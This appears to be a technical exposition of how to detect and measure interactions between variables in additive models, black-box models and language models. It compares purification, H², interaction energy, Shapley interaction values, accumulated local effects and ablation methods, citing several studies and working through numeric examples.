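In a plain GA2M or a pairwise network, a pair term can contain main effects of its own variables. Sources disagree about whether EBM removes them, a step called purification. *Interpretable Survival Analysis for Heart Failure Risk Prediction* (2023) describes purification as part of EBM's fitting process, while Hu and colleagues state that EBM does not purify. Users should therefore check the fitted pair terms for main effects.

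GAMI-Net, another network of one-variable and two-variable terms, discourages the overlap during training. It first trains the main effects and drops the unimportant ones. It then uses FAST to choose among pairs in which at least one variable still has a main effect, trains those pairs, and finally adjusts all the terms together. The pair rule saves time, but it excludes an interaction like XOR if neither variable has a main effect. For each main effect fj and pair term fjk, training adds a "clarity" penalty proportional to

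|(1/n) Σ fj(xj) fjk(xj, xk)|,

where the sum covers the n training cases. The penalty is zero when the two terms are uncorrelated.

Sun and colleagues show that this condition is too weak. Suppose the model outputs x1 · x2, and the data are spread evenly over the triangle where both variables are positive and their sum is at most 1. One split gives x2 a main effect of (x2 − 1/3)/10 and gives x1 none. Another does the reverse. Both have a clarity penalty of exactly zero, even though they assign the main effect to different variables. This is possible because the penalty compares the pair term only with the fitted main effect, whereas the functional ANOVA compares it with every function of the variable. If the fitted main effect is zero, the penalty is zero whatever the pair term contains.

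Sun and colleagues' model, pureGAM, builds the full condition into training and fits all the terms together. It represents categories with numerical codes that make the averages zero automatically. For example, if a variable's categories A, B and C have shares of 1/3, 4/9 and 2/9, the model codes them as (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−3/2, −2). Both columns average zero over the data, so any main effect built from them does too. The codes for pairs work similarly. For numeric variables, pureGAM estimates the density of the data and penalises averages that differ from zero, so the condition holds only approximately. PureGAM came closer to satisfying the condition than GAMI-Net on all 23 real data sets in the comparison, and it predicted more accurately on 17.

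Sun and colleagues used pureGAM to predict how long people take to complete online surveys. The pair term for text questions and choice questions was −1.7 minutes when a survey had few of both, +2.0 and +3.1 when it had many of only one kind, and −3.7 when it had many of both. In any pure two-by-two table, the signs must alternate and the value in the rarest cell must be the largest in absolute value. The −3.7 means only that many questions of both kinds add less time than their separate effects suggest, and the total time may still increase. The analysts inferred that people lose patience with long surveys and rush through them, which could explain the result, but so could other causes.

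GAMI-Lin-T removes the overlap after training. For each pair, it fits an additive model to the output of the pair term, subtracts the two resulting curves from the term, and adds them to the main effects. Purification has the same purpose, but it alternates between rows and columns instead of estimating both curves at once.

Hu and colleagues compared the three approaches on a million mortgage records. The models predicted whether a loan would run into serious trouble, such as bankruptcy or at least 180 days of missed payments. They were about equally good at ranking loans by risk, scoring 0.850 to 0.856 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. But their main effects differed. The main effect of the horizon, the number of quarters between the latest account data and the date of the prediction, ranked seventh in importance in GAMI-Lin-T, tenth in GAMI-Net, and outside the top ten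 in EBM. Its curve was also flatter in EBM and GAMI-Net than in GAMI-Lin-T.

In EBM and GAMI-Net, the rest of the horizon's effect was in its interaction with early delinquency, which means that the borrower had missed payments for a few months. For loans without early delinquency, this term rose with the horizon in both models but was almost flat in GAMI-Lin-T. Only 7.7% of the loans were in early delinquency, so a pair term that averages zero at each horizon must be close to zero for the other 92.3%. A clear upward trend in such a large group is therefore a misplaced main effect. A bank that looked only at the main-effect plots would have underestimated the role of the horizon in EBM and GAMI-Net.

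### Distilling a black box

Analysts can also use an additive model with pairwise terms to describe a black box. In this form of distillation, they fit the additive model to the black box's predictions instead of the recorded outcomes. The share of the variance in those predictions that the additive model reproduces measures how much of the black box's behaviour its terms describe on that data. Distillation can help show whether the black box contains an interaction, but not whether the data support it, because an accurate copy includes any noise that the black box has fitted.

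The interpretation depends heavily on how much the terms leave out. *Distilling Black-Box Machine Learning into a Small, Self-Explaining Language Model* (Pan, Meng and Suk, 2026) decomposed estimates of how much advanced mathematics courses raise a student's chance of going to a four-year college. The estimates came from an X-learner, a method that combines machine learning models to estimate a treatment's effect on each person. They averaged 23 percentage points across 9,167 American students.

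Pan and colleagues analyzed these estimates with accumulated local effects instead of fitting a GA2M. This method divides a variable into narrow ranges, measures how the estimate changes across each range using only the students in it, and adds up the changes to form a curve. They then searched for the pair of variables that explained the most of the variance that main effects left unexplained. Main effects accounted for 67.7% of the variance in the estimates, and the one pair they retained, prior mathematics achievement and school climate, added 6.6%, leaving out the other 25.7%.

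The output being split here is a treatment effect, so a main effect of prior achievement means that achievement moderates the effect of the courses. The retained pair is a three-variable interaction if we count the courses as a variable.

The one-variable curves describe most of the variation in the estimates. The next strongest pair would have added only 2.3%, so no other single pair in the search stands out. But the unexplained quarter of the variance is almost four times as large as the share from the retained interaction, so the X-learner may contain more than one interaction. The search covered only pairs of numeric variables and could not have found an interaction with the type of school, for example. Pan and colleagues suggest that the remainder may reflect covariance between the terms and residual variation. It is substantial for individual students, because the estimates have a standard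 deviation of 12.2 percentage points and a quarter of their variance corresponds to a typical error of about 6 points.

The split is an even less reliable guide to the true effects. Pan and colleagues also simulated students whose true effects were half main effects and half a single interaction. When they decomposed the true effects, main effects explained 50% of the variance, and adding the interaction raised this to 97%. When they decomposed the X-learner's estimates, the figures were 73% and 79%, so the X-learner made the effects look much more additive than they were. On the real data the figures were similar, 68% and 74%, which Pan and colleagues read as mostly additive with "one modest but real interaction". But their simulation shows that a strong interaction could produce similar figures.

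They then trained a small language model to reproduce the estimates and explain them in words. This second round of distillation made the retained interaction less visible again. For 1,834 students held out of training, the interaction appeared in 28% of the reference explanations based directly on the decomposition and in 16% of the language model's explanations.

### Proving which variables settle a prediction

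Interactions also make it harder to give a guaranteed explanation of an individual decision. Suppose an applicant wants the shortest list of variables that, if held at their current values, keep the classification the same however the others vary within set limits. Software called a verifier can prove that a list does this for a neural network, but each proof may take a long time.

In a neural additive model without interactions, finding the shortest list is fairly easy. The verifier computes how much each variable alone could reduce the score. If the score is 5 points above the threshold and four variables could reduce it by 1, 2, 3 and 4 points, we can let the first two vary, since they remove at most 3 points. Letting the third vary too could remove 6. The shortest list therefore contains the last two variables. The number of verifier queries grows only in proportion to the size of the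 model.

With interactions, how much the prediction can change when one variable varies depends on which others may vary too. In *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) study any-order neural additive models, whose terms may each use any number of variables. They prove that, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, finding the shortest list can require exponentially many queries in the worst case, even if no term uses more than some fixed number of variables. They do not prove that this holds when the fixed number is two.

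They offer two ways to avoid the problem. The first requires a stronger guarantee, which must hold even if a variable that appears in several terms takes a different value in each. Suppose x2 appears in two terms. The first equals −2 when x2 is 0 and 3 when x2 is 1, and the second equals 3 when x2 is 0 and −2 when x2 is 1. Their sum is always 1. But if x2 could be 0 in the first term and 1 in the second, the sum would be −4, and the method would reject a list that is sufficient. Its lists are therefore always valid but sometimes longer than necessary.

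The second is to keep the interactions sparse, so that chains of overlapping terms connect only small groups of variables. The method can then treat each group as one unit and find the shortest possible list with a manageable number of queries. On nine data sets with pairwise terms, its lists were on average shorter than those from two methods that remove variables one at a time. For German credit data, for example, they contained 31% of the variables, compared with 55% and 66%. The sparse models were at most 1.1 percentage points less accurate than models with every pair.

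## Measuring an interaction inside a black-box model

An additive model with pairwise terms stores each interaction in a table that an analyst can plot. A random forest or an ordinary neural network has no such tables, so the analyst has to construct them. The most common method needs only the model's predictions.

### From predictions to interaction energy

Suppose a model predicts insurance claims from nine variables, and we want to know whether car age and driver age interact in it. We take a sample of real policies, set the car age to 4 and the driver age to 30 in every one of them, leave the other seven variables alone, and average the predictions. That average fills one cell of a table. Repeating this for other ages fills the rest and gives the partial-dependence surface:

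F(a, b) = (1/n) Σ f(a, b, other variables of case i)

In their simulations, Gao and Sun use 12 values per variable and 3,000 sampled cases, so each pair of variables has 144 cells and takes 432,000 predictions. Some of the altered cases may describe drivers who could not exist, and the model's predictions for them are less reliable.

The surface still contains the main effects of both variables, so we remove them by centring the rows and columns, as in the earlier example. The interaction energy, Δ, is the mean square of what remains. In the interacting table from the first section, the remainders have absolute values of 6.67 in four cells and 13.33 in the other two, so the energy is (4 × 44.4 + 2 × 177.8)/6 = 88.9. Its square root, 9.4, is the typical size of the interaction in the units of the prediction.

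Gao and Sun prove that the energy is the squared distance between the surface and the closest additive table. The energy is zero exactly when the surface is additive, and it does not change when any one-variable function is added to the model. But it depends on the scale of the predictions. Langbein, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) prove in *Functional Decomposition and Shapley Interactions for Interpreting Survival Models* that a standard survival model with no interactions in the logarithm of the momentary risk has interactions in the survival probabilities. An analyst looking for pairs for an additive model should therefore compute the energy on the link scale.

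Averaging over the other variables can also hide an interaction. Suppose a model outputs x1 · x2 · x3, and each variable is independently 1 or −1 with equal probability. When x3 is 1, the table for x1 and x2 contains their product, and when x3 is −1, it contains the negative of that product. Averaging over x3 gives zero in every cell, so the energy is zero for this pair, and the same is true of the other two pairs.

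*Predictive learning via rule ensembles* (Friedman and Popescu, 2008) describes a check that detects this. For each variable, the check starts with the model's output and subtracts its average dependence on that variable and its average dependence on all the others together. In the example both averages are zero, so the whole output remains as interaction.

### Why H² can rank the weakest pair first

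Friedman and Popescu's best-known statistic, H², is the energy divided by the total variation of the surface:

H² = Δ/(M + Δ),

where M is the mean square of one main effect plus the mean square of the other. In the interacting table M is 300, so H² is 88.9/388.9, or 0.23. Friedman and Popescu average over the observed cases, while Gao and Sun use a regular grid, but both versions compare the same two quantities.

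H² measures how much of two variables' joint effect is lost when we describe it with a separate curve for each variable. This makes its square root, H, a reasonable choice for *A Next-Generation Snow Albedo Parameterization for Climate Modeling using Constrained Machine Learning*, which uses it to justify summarizing a network by single-variable effects. But the paper interprets H² as a share of the variance in the network's predictions, when it is a share of the variance in that pair's joint effect. A pair that hardly affects the predictions can therefore still have a high H².

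Gao and Sun give an extreme example. Four independent inputs are each 1 or −1 with equal probability, and a fitted model outputs

f = 10x1 + x1x2 + εx3x4.

The true function has only the first two terms. The last one represents something that the model picked up by mistake, and ε shrinks as the model improves. The surface of x1 and x2 is:

| | x2 = −1 | x2 = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x1 = −1 | −9 | −11 |
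| x1 = 1 | 9 | 11 |

The row means are −10 and 10 and the column means are zero, so subtracting them leaves 1 or −1 in each cell. The energy is 1 and M is 100, so H² is 1/(100 + 1) = 1/101. The surface of x3 and x4 contains only ε and −ε, so its energy is ε². Because it has no main effects, its H² is ε²/ε² = 1, however small ε is. With ε = 0.001, the mistaken pair has a millionth of the true pair's energy but 101 times its H². Energy ranks the two pairs correctly whenever ε is below 1.

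H² ranks a pair with less energy above a pair with more whenever the first pair has the smaller ratio M/Δ. This happens easily in practice because true interactions often involve variables with large main effects, which lower their H². Irrelevant variables have almost no main effects, and just 20 of them form 190 pairs.

Friedman and Popescu warned that H² tests whether an interaction is present and may not reflect its importance, and they advised computing it only for variables that matter to the model. They also suggested dividing by the variation of the model's predictions instead. This divisor is the same for every pair, so it doesn't change how the pairs rank by energy.

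Later users still found spurious interactions with H. Greenwell, Boehmke and McCarthy (2018), in *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure*, fitted boosted trees to a standard test function in which only x1 and x2 interact. H was highest for two pairs of irrelevant variables. Inglis, Parnell and Hurley (2021), in *Visualizing Variable Importance and Variable Interaction Effects in Machine Learning Models*, fitted a random forest to the same function and found strong apparent interactions among the five irrelevant variables. Dropping H's denominator removed most of these but did not help with correlated inputs. When Inglis and colleagues gave x4 and x5 a correlation of about 0.92, a moderate interaction appeared between them, although the function has none.

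The size of H² is also hard to interpret. According to *Interpretable Machine Learning for Survival Analysis* (2024), no agreed thresholds separate weak interactions from strong ones, and the statistic can exceed 1. One example is the function x1x2 − 0.9x1², where x1 and x2 are normal with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.9. The interaction x1x2 has a variance of 1.81 over the data. But x2 stays close to 0.9x1, so the two terms nearly cancel, and the whole function has a variance of only 0.19. H² over the data is therefore about 9.5. On a grid that weights the two variables independently, H² cannot exceed 1.

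### A ranking test on twelve known functions

Gao and Sun compared several scores on twelve functions with known interactions. For each function, they generated 32 datasets of 10,000 cases and trained both XGBoost and a neural network. For the networks, they included two methods that look inside the model. Integrated Hessians uses the model's derivatives, and Neural Interaction Detection uses its weights. Recall@15 is the share of the true interacting pairs that a score ranks in its top 15.

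| Score | Model | Recall@15 |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction energy | XGBoost | 0.88 |
| TreeSHAP | XGBoost | 0.87 |
| H² | XGBoost | 0.48 |
| Interaction energy | Neural network | 0.95 |
| Integrated Hessians | Neural network | 0.94 |
| Neural Interaction Detection | Neural network | 0.67 |

Energy and H² were computed from the same XGBoost models and grids, so the denominator alone accounts for the gap between 0.88 and 0.48. In a subset of the runs, 88% of the false pairs in H²'s top 15 consisted of two irrelevant variables. In one run, ten of the 435 pairs were true. Those ten had the highest energies, but only five made H²'s top 15. The other ten places went to pairs of irrelevant variables whose energies were at least 10,000 times smaller than the weakest true pair's.

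Even a perfect interaction score might not reach a recall of 1, because for ten of the functions a pair counts as true if both variables appear in the same term of the formula, however weak their interaction. Gao and Sun calculated that 40 of these 104 pairs have an interaction smaller than 2% of the function's spread, and that two of the 40 have none. The test also checks only how the pairs are ranked, so deciding how many of them are real takes further evidence.

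### Shapley interaction values

Energy gives one number for a pair of variables across the whole data set, while Shapley methods start from a single prediction. Let v(S) be the model's average prediction when we know only the values of the variables in S. A variable's Shapley value is the change in v when we learn that variable's value, averaged over all the orders in which we could learn the variables.

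Take the bottom right cell of the interacting table, where x1 = 3, x2 = 1 and the prediction is 130. With equal weights, the average prediction is 103.33 if we know nothing, 100 if we know only x1, and 120 if we know only x2. The interaction is

v(x1, x2) − v(x1) − v(x2) + v(nothing) = 130 − 100 − 120 + 103.33 = 13.33,

which is the value that centring left in that cell. Learning x1 first changes the prediction by −3.33, and learning it second changes it by +10, so its Shapley value is 3.33. The main effect of x1 in this cell is −3.33. The Shapley value has the opposite sign because it includes half of the interaction, 6.67. A reader who sees only the Shapley value cannot tell that x1 lowers the prediction on its own.

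SHAP interaction values undo this mixing. They give each variable in a pair half of the pair's interaction, and a variable's main effect is its Shapley value minus its share of all its interactions. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) applies them to a model in which systolic blood pressure interacts strongly with age. After the interactions are subtracted, people with the same blood pressure have nearly the same main effect for blood pressure. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) gives a fast algorithm for tree models, which computes each variable's Shapley values with the other variable in the pair present and with it absent. An analyst can rank pairs for a whole model by averaging their absolute interaction values over many cases.

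With more than two variables, the calculation averages over which of the other variables are known. For x1 · x2 · x3 with independent values of 1 and −1, the interaction of x1 and x2 is zero if x3 is unknown and equals the whole product if x3 is known. The Shapley interaction is the average of these, half the product. Shapley values can therefore attribute a three-variable interaction to pairs of variables even when it does not appear in any partial-dependence surface.

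The result also depends on how we average over the unknown variables. Langbein and colleagues show that if we use only cases that match the known values, a variable that the model ignores can appear to have an effect because it is correlated with another. Drawing the unknown variables independently of the known ones prevents this but, like partial dependence, creates unrealistic cases.

An interaction value doesn't show what kind of relationship produced it. Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, points out that OR with both inputs on and AND with only one input on have the same Shapley interaction. Oh therefore also measures what a variable does when all the others take values from random cases, what it does when they keep their actual values, and what the others do without it. For inputs that are on half the time, the results for x1 are:

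| | OR, both on | AND, only x1 on |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of x1 alone | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Effect of x1 in context | 0 | 0 |
| Interaction (in context minus alone) | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Effect of x2 without x1 | 0.25 | −0.25 |

Only the last row differs. In the OR case, x2 has already raised the output, so x1 is redundant. In the AND case, x2 blocks x1, which Oh calls gating. Oh's labels separated the two cases in about three quarters of the tests, while interaction values alone never did. The method was slightly less accurate than dedicated Shapley indices at finding interacting pairs. In a model of medical insurance costs, it showed that smoking has a large effect on its own and that its interaction with the other variables changes sign at a body-mass index of 30.

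### Derivatives and weights of a neural network

If f is smooth, x1 and x2 interact wherever the slope in x1 changes with x2, which means the second derivative ∂²f/∂x1∂x2 is not zero. Checking this at a single point can miss an interaction, because a network's output may be flat near the data points and change only between them. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020) solve this in *Explaining Explanations* by averaging the second derivative over a path.

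Their starting point is Integrated Gradients. This method moves in a straight line from a baseline input x′ to the actual input x, averages the slope in each variable along the way, and multiplies it by the change in that variable. The results add up to f(x) − f(x′). Each result is itself a function of the inputs, so Janizek and colleagues apply the method a second time to find how much one variable contributes to the importance of another. For two different variables this gives

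Γij = (xi − xi′)(xj − xj′) ∫∫ αβ · ∂²f/∂xi∂xj dα dβ,

with the derivative taken at x′ + αβ(x − x′) and both integrals running from 0 to 1.

For f = x1x2 and a baseline of zero, the derivative is 1 and each integral contributes a factor of 1/2, so Γ12 and Γ21 are both x1x2/4. The remaining half of the output goes to Γ11 and Γ22, which Janizek and colleagues interpret as the main effects of x1 and x2. If the two variables are independent and have mean zero, however, this function has no main effects in the functional ANOVA. The method's high score in the ranking test therefore does not justify reading its main effects as those of the functional ANOVA.

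Many networks use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. Such a network is made of linear pieces, so its second derivatives are zero almost everywhere, even if it contains strong interactions. Janizek and colleagues replace each ReLU with SoftPlus, a similar function with a rounded corner, without retraining the network. Their method is slower than others for a few inputs but scales better to many. They estimated that a sampling version of Shapley interactions would take 1,000 hours for 1,000 cases with 500 inputs each.

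Tsang, Cheng and Liu (2017), in *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights*, score interactions from the network's weights, without using predictions or derivatives. Two inputs can interact only if they reach a common unit, and the method looks for such units in the first layer. For each unit, it takes the smaller of the two inputs' absolute weights and multiplies it by the unit's influence on the output, which it computes from the absolute weights of all later layers. The pair's score is the sum over all the units. For example, a unit with an influence of 2 adds 1 to the score if the weights are 3 and 0.5, but 2 if both weights are 1. Taking the smaller weight ensures that a unit adds nothing if one of the inputs isn't connected to it.

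Two inputs can share a unit without interacting. If x1 and x2 lie between −1 and 1, a ReLU unit that computes x1 + x2 + 10 is always positive, so it only adds the two inputs. The unit still raises their score. A network can also use shared units to represent main effects. Tsang and colleagues counter this by training a small separate network for each variable alongside the main one.

This helped on some of their ten test functions and hurt on another, which contains the square root of x8² + x9² + x10². The separate networks approximated that term with three independent curves, and the interaction largely disappeared from the main network. For that function, the probability that a true pair scored higher than a false one fell from 0.98 to 0.70. The average over all ten functions was 0.92 with or without the separate networks, compared with 0.76 for H in Friedman and Popescu's own software.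 The recall of 0.67 in Gao and Sun's test suggests that the weights are useful for a first screen but miss pairs that can be found from the network's predictions.

### Differences within small cells

Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, introduced accumulated local effects to avoid unrealistic inputs. Pan and colleagues used the one-variable version to split their estimates of the effect of advanced mathematics courses. For a pair of variables, it works like this:

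1. Divide the range of each variable into intervals, which together form a grid of rectangular cells.
2. For each case, move the two variables to the four corners of the cell that contains the case, and keep its other variables fixed. Add the predictions at the two corners on one diagonal and subtract the other two.
3. Average these differences over the cases in each cell.
4. Add up the averages from the lower left corner of the grid to each point, then remove the one-variable effects and the mean.

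Step 2 applies the rectangle test from the first section to one small cell at a time. The test cancels out any function of one variable. Each case's two values change only within its own cell, so the model never has to predict for a distant combination of them. The method needs four predictions per case regardless of the size of the grid, while partial dependence needs one per case for every cell, which is 625 times as many with 50 values per variable.

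Partial dependence, the functional ANOVA and accumulated local effects can give different main effects for the same function. For the product X1 · X2 of two normal variables with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.5, the main effect of X1 is zero with partial dependence, 0.4(x² − 1) with the functional ANOVA, and 0.5(x² − 1) with accumulated local effects. All three methods find an interaction, and their interaction terms differ only by functions of one variable. Apley considers it unclear which main effect is more meaningful here, and advises against interpreting main effects separately when there is a strong interaction.

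### Recovering the form of an interaction

An insurer can use a score to choose which pair of variables to add to a tariff, but the score doesn't show what formula to use. *SAILS* (Heiß, Herbinger and colleagues, June 2026) proposes a way to find the formula. The method divides the range of one variable, x1, into intervals and calculates the slope of the model's prediction across each interval for every case in it. If x1 does not interact with anything, all cases at the same x1 have the same slope, so any variation among them must come from interactions.

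To find the source of the variation, Heiß and colleagues fit an additive model to the slopes in each interval, with one curve for each of the other variables. The way these curves change between intervals reveals the form of the interaction. One of their examples is

f = 3x1 + 2x1x2² + x1² · exp(x3) + sin(πx1x4).

The function's slope in x1 is 3 + 2x2² + 2x1 · exp(x3) + πx4 · cos(πx1x4). The curve for x2 is the same in every interval of x1, so the interaction is linear in x1, and one plot of x2 describes it completely. The curve for x3 keeps its shape but grows or shrinks with x1, so the interaction is a function of x1 multiplied by a function of x3. The curve for x4 changes shape, so the interaction can't be written as such a product, and SAILS adds up the curves across the intervals to draw the whole interaction.

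SAILS also flags which variables interact with x1 by testing whether each curve is flat. Heiß and colleagues call this a heuristic. The tests assume random errors, but the slopes come directly from the model and contain none. Heiß and colleagues report that the method works well for two-variable interactions but has limitations when inputs are strongly correlated or three or more variables interact. Correlation shifts the curves up or down from one interval to the next, so a linear interaction may no longer look linear. An additive model also cannot represent the slopes if x1 interacts with two other variables jointly. A poor fit to the slopes is a warning of such a joint interaction.

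### What the best additive approximation leaves over

Distillation can also isolate interactions if the additive model has no pairwise terms. The part of the black box's predictions that the additive model cannot reproduce then counts as the interaction. König, Günther and von Luxburg (2024), in *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution*, define interactions between two groups of variables this way. They approximate the model with the sum of a function of the first group and a function of the second, choosing both to minimize mean squared error. Each function may contain any interactions within its own group, so the remainder contains only interactions between the groups. If one group is a single variable, the remainder contains all of its interactions with the other variables.

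König and colleagues prove that an approximation is best if and only if the remainder averages to zero at every value of either group. With only two variables, this is the functional ANOVA condition under the joint distribution of the data, so the method gives the same interaction as purification weighted by that distribution.

The method can find interactions that comparisons of accuracy miss. In one of König and colleagues' examples, the outcome is X1 + X2 + √6 · X1X2, and the variables are normal with variance 1 and correlation 0.5. Either variable alone explains half of the outcome's variance, and the two together explain all of it. These figures don't reveal the interaction, because X1 + X2 with independent variables would produce the same ones. The overlap between the correlated variables reduces their joint contribution by exactly as much as the interaction raises it. However, the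 best additive approximation leaves about 26% of the variance unexplained.

For real data, König and colleagues fit the additive model to the recorded outcomes instead of to a model's predictions, because they want to learn about the data. Either way, the additive model has to be flexible enough to capture the main effects. If a black box outputs x1² and we approximate it with straight lines, the curvature ends up in the remainder, and we mistake a main effect for an interaction.

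## Main effects and interactions in language models

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every token, a word or piece of a word, that could come next. Researchers first have to decide what to treat as a variable, because the model has no fixed list of inputs such as car age and driver age. They can use a slot in a prompt template and fill it with different words. They can also treat each word in a single prompt as a variable that is either present or masked. A third option is to use features, which are patterns of activity inside the network that seem to stand for something, such as coffee. Researchers can choose any combination of slot words and masks, but the text determines how often features occur together, so features are correlated in the same way as variables in ordinary data.

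### Crossing the slots of a prompt

*A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance* (2026) describes the basic design. The researcher divides a prompt into parts, writes several versions of each part, and runs the model on every combination. Three parts with four versions each give 64 prompts. Every version of one part appears equally often with every version of the others, so the parts are uncorrelated. Hoeffding's formulas therefore give the correct functional ANOVA, and the researcher doesn't have to estimate the input distribution.

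*Brittlebench* (2026) divides the variance in a model's correctness among question difficulty, changes to the prompt and random variation between runs. It treats the prompt changes as nested within questions, so their share of the variance combines their average effect with their interaction with the question.

The number of prompts needed for full crossing also doubles with each optional instruction, reaching 32,768 with 15. *TCARD* (2026) considers only prompts that contain exactly three of the 15, which leaves 455 combinations. But knowing which of 14 instructions are present then determines whether the fifteenth is, so the main effects are no longer unique. We could add 1 to every main effect and subtract 3 from the constant without changing any prediction.

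Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied the functional ANOVA to a fully crossed design in *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks*. Each prompt gives the first and last month of a conference, states that a second period is equally long, and names only its starting month. If the three months are January, March and May, the next word should be July. Each of the three month slots, A, B and C, can hold any of the twelve months, which makes 1,728 prompts. The researchers ran the full set ten times with different names, dates and synonyms for "conference". Their main model was Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 32 layers. Its first choice was correct for 62% of the prompts, and the correct month was among its top three choices for 85%.

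A language model's activation is the list of numbers that the network computes at the last token after each layer. Each activation can be written as the sum of a mean, three main effects (one for each slot), three pair terms and one three-way term, all of them vectors. Because the slots are uncorrelated, the mean squared lengths of the main effects and interactions add up to the total variation, so each has a definite share of it.

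The model needs interactions to do this task because the answer depends on the difference B − A, counted around the year. If we hold A at January and let B run through all 12 months, the difference takes each value once. The same happens if we fix A or B at any other month, so a function of the difference has the same average for every A and every B, which means it has no main effects. Similarly, the answer C + B − A can only appear in the three-way term.

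The share of the A–B term peaked at layer 15 and started to fall around layers 17 and 18, where the share of the three-way term rose sharply. Arora and colleagues plot the four interaction shares for each layer but give no overall figure for the additive part, which is the remainder. The balance between main effects and interactions depends on the task. *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations* (2026) split the variance in a similar way for models that solved 20 programming problems in several programming languages. In the middle layers, the main effect of the function that the program computes became a major source of variance, while the programming language mattered more in the early and late layers.

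To check what the terms contain, Arora and colleagues also averaged the A–B term over all pairs of months with the same difference and measured what fraction of its squared length remained. This fraction is 1 if the term depends only on the difference and about 0.09 if the term is random. It was high for the A–B term, but also for the B–C and C–A terms, although the task doesn't require those differences.

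In one control prompt, the model only had to name the month after C. In another, it had to repeat the second month in a list. The pair terms were small in both, but they still depended strongly on the differences between months. This suggests that just having several months in a prompt can produce this pattern. The three-way term stayed close to zero.

### Removing and changing a term

An interaction in an activation may have no effect on the answer. To test this, Arora and colleagues subtracted one term from the activation at a single layer and ran the rest of the model normally. Removing the A–B term did the most damage around layers 15 to 17. Removing the three-way term sharply reduced accuracy after layer 17. Removing the B–C or C–A term made little difference at any layer, so the model apparently doesn't use those two terms, even though they are well organized.

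The researchers then kept only the mean and one interaction term and discarded the rest. The A–B term was enough to preserve accuracy until about layer 17. After that, the three-way term was enough, and the model did better than with no intervention. They suggest that the discarded terms interfere with the last steps of the computation. When they removed the A–B term at layer 15, the three-way term did not jump at layer 18 as it usually does, which is good evidence that the model builds the three-way term from the A–B term.

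Their steering experiments tested whether the model uses the difference between the months itself. For each difference, they averaged the A–B term over all matching pairs. To move the answer four months later, they added the average for a difference four months larger and subtracted the average for the actual difference. This worked best in layers 15 to 17. Steering with the three-way term, averaged by answer, worked from layer 18 onward. The A–B term came before the three-way term in all seven models they tested, and also for weekdays, musical notes and, where the model's tokens allowed it, hours.

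These interventions establish cause and effect inside the model. The ablations depend on the functional ANOVA because they remove one of its terms and leave the others. The steering experiments depend on it less. Arora and colleagues prove that their steering vector equals the difference between two plain averages of activations, which can be computed without the decomposition.

### Words as variables

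Suppose a prompt contains "He is a green hand", where "green hand" means a beginner, and we want to know how the two words combine. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, use this sentence as an example. The following numbers are invented. We mask "green", "hand", both or neither, and record the log-odds that the model continues with "beginner":

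| Words left in place | Log-odds | Effect assigned to these words |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | −4.0 | −4.0 (constant) |
| "green" | −3.5 | 0.5 |
| "hand" | −3.8 | 0.2 |
| Both | 1.0 | 4.3 |

The last effect is 1.0 + 3.5 + 3.8 − 4.0 = 4.3, the same rectangle test as in the first section. It is an AND interaction, because the model's score receives it only when both words are present. For a larger set of words S, the effect is

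I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |L|) v(L),

where L runs through all subsets of S, |L| is the number of words in L, and v(L) is the log-odds with only the words in L left in place.

These effects are measured from the fully masked prompt, while those in the functional ANOVA are measured from an average. "Green" adds 0.5 when "hand" is masked, which is its single-word effect, and 4.8 when "hand" is present. Weighting the two cases equally gives an average effect of 2.65.

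We can correctly describe the effect of redundant words in two ways, as with the yes-or-no variables earlier. In a review that calls the service terrible and the food awful, either "terrible" or "awful" may be enough to signal a complaint. If the log-odds of a negative label rise by 2 whether one or both words are present, we can assign 2 to each word and −2 to their AND interaction, or we can assign a single 2 to an OR interaction, which applies when at least one of the words is present.

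Lou, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference*, choose between such descriptions by dividing every output into an AND part and an OR part, using the division that minimizes the sum of all absolute effects. Here that sum is 2 for the OR description and 6 for the AND description, so the rule selects OR.

Lou and colleagues select ten meaningful words from each prompt and leave the others in place as background. They run the model on all 1,024 combinations of masked words and typically find 50 to 150 interactions of noticeable size among about 2,000 candidates. They point out that the interactions reproduce the model's output on every masked prompt, but 1,024 effects can reproduce any 1,024 numbers, so an exact match is not evidence that the model works this way. The small number of large effects is better evidence, although the rule also favours sparse descriptions.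 Qin and colleagues found that the strongest 3% to 5% of interactions closely matched the output on all masked prompts.

### Agreement across models and templates

Lou and colleagues compared the interactions that different models use to predict the same token. They counted an interaction as shared if it appeared in both models with the same sign. Among the more advanced models, such as Qwen3-8B and LLaMA3-8B, shared interactions accounted for 61% to 77% of the score. The share was lower for older models such as BERT-large.

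Despite that percentage, the models shared only 2 to 22 interactions for each predicted token and did not share 58 to 78. The measure adds up the effects within each group before comparing the groups, so positive and negative effects can cancel. If the shared effects total 3 and the others are +5 and −4, the shared effects make up 75% of the total, although the absolute values of the others add up to 9. Lou and colleagues regard the cancelling effects as something like noise. They chose tokens that both models ranked highly, which may favour agreement, and used only 20 prompts from each of two collections of text.

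Qin and colleagues gave 50 open models the same multiple-choice questions in five prompt templates that differed only in details such as capital letters and separators. On a question about which of four animals does not lay eggs, changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" switched a model's answer from dogs, which is correct, to chickens. The interaction between "lay" and "eggs" barely changed, from 0.62 to 0.61, but the one between "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06.

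Across all questions where the answer changed, about half of the noticeable interactions changed sign, and only 3% to 7% kept their sign and roughly their size. Most interactions were unstable even when the answer stayed the same.

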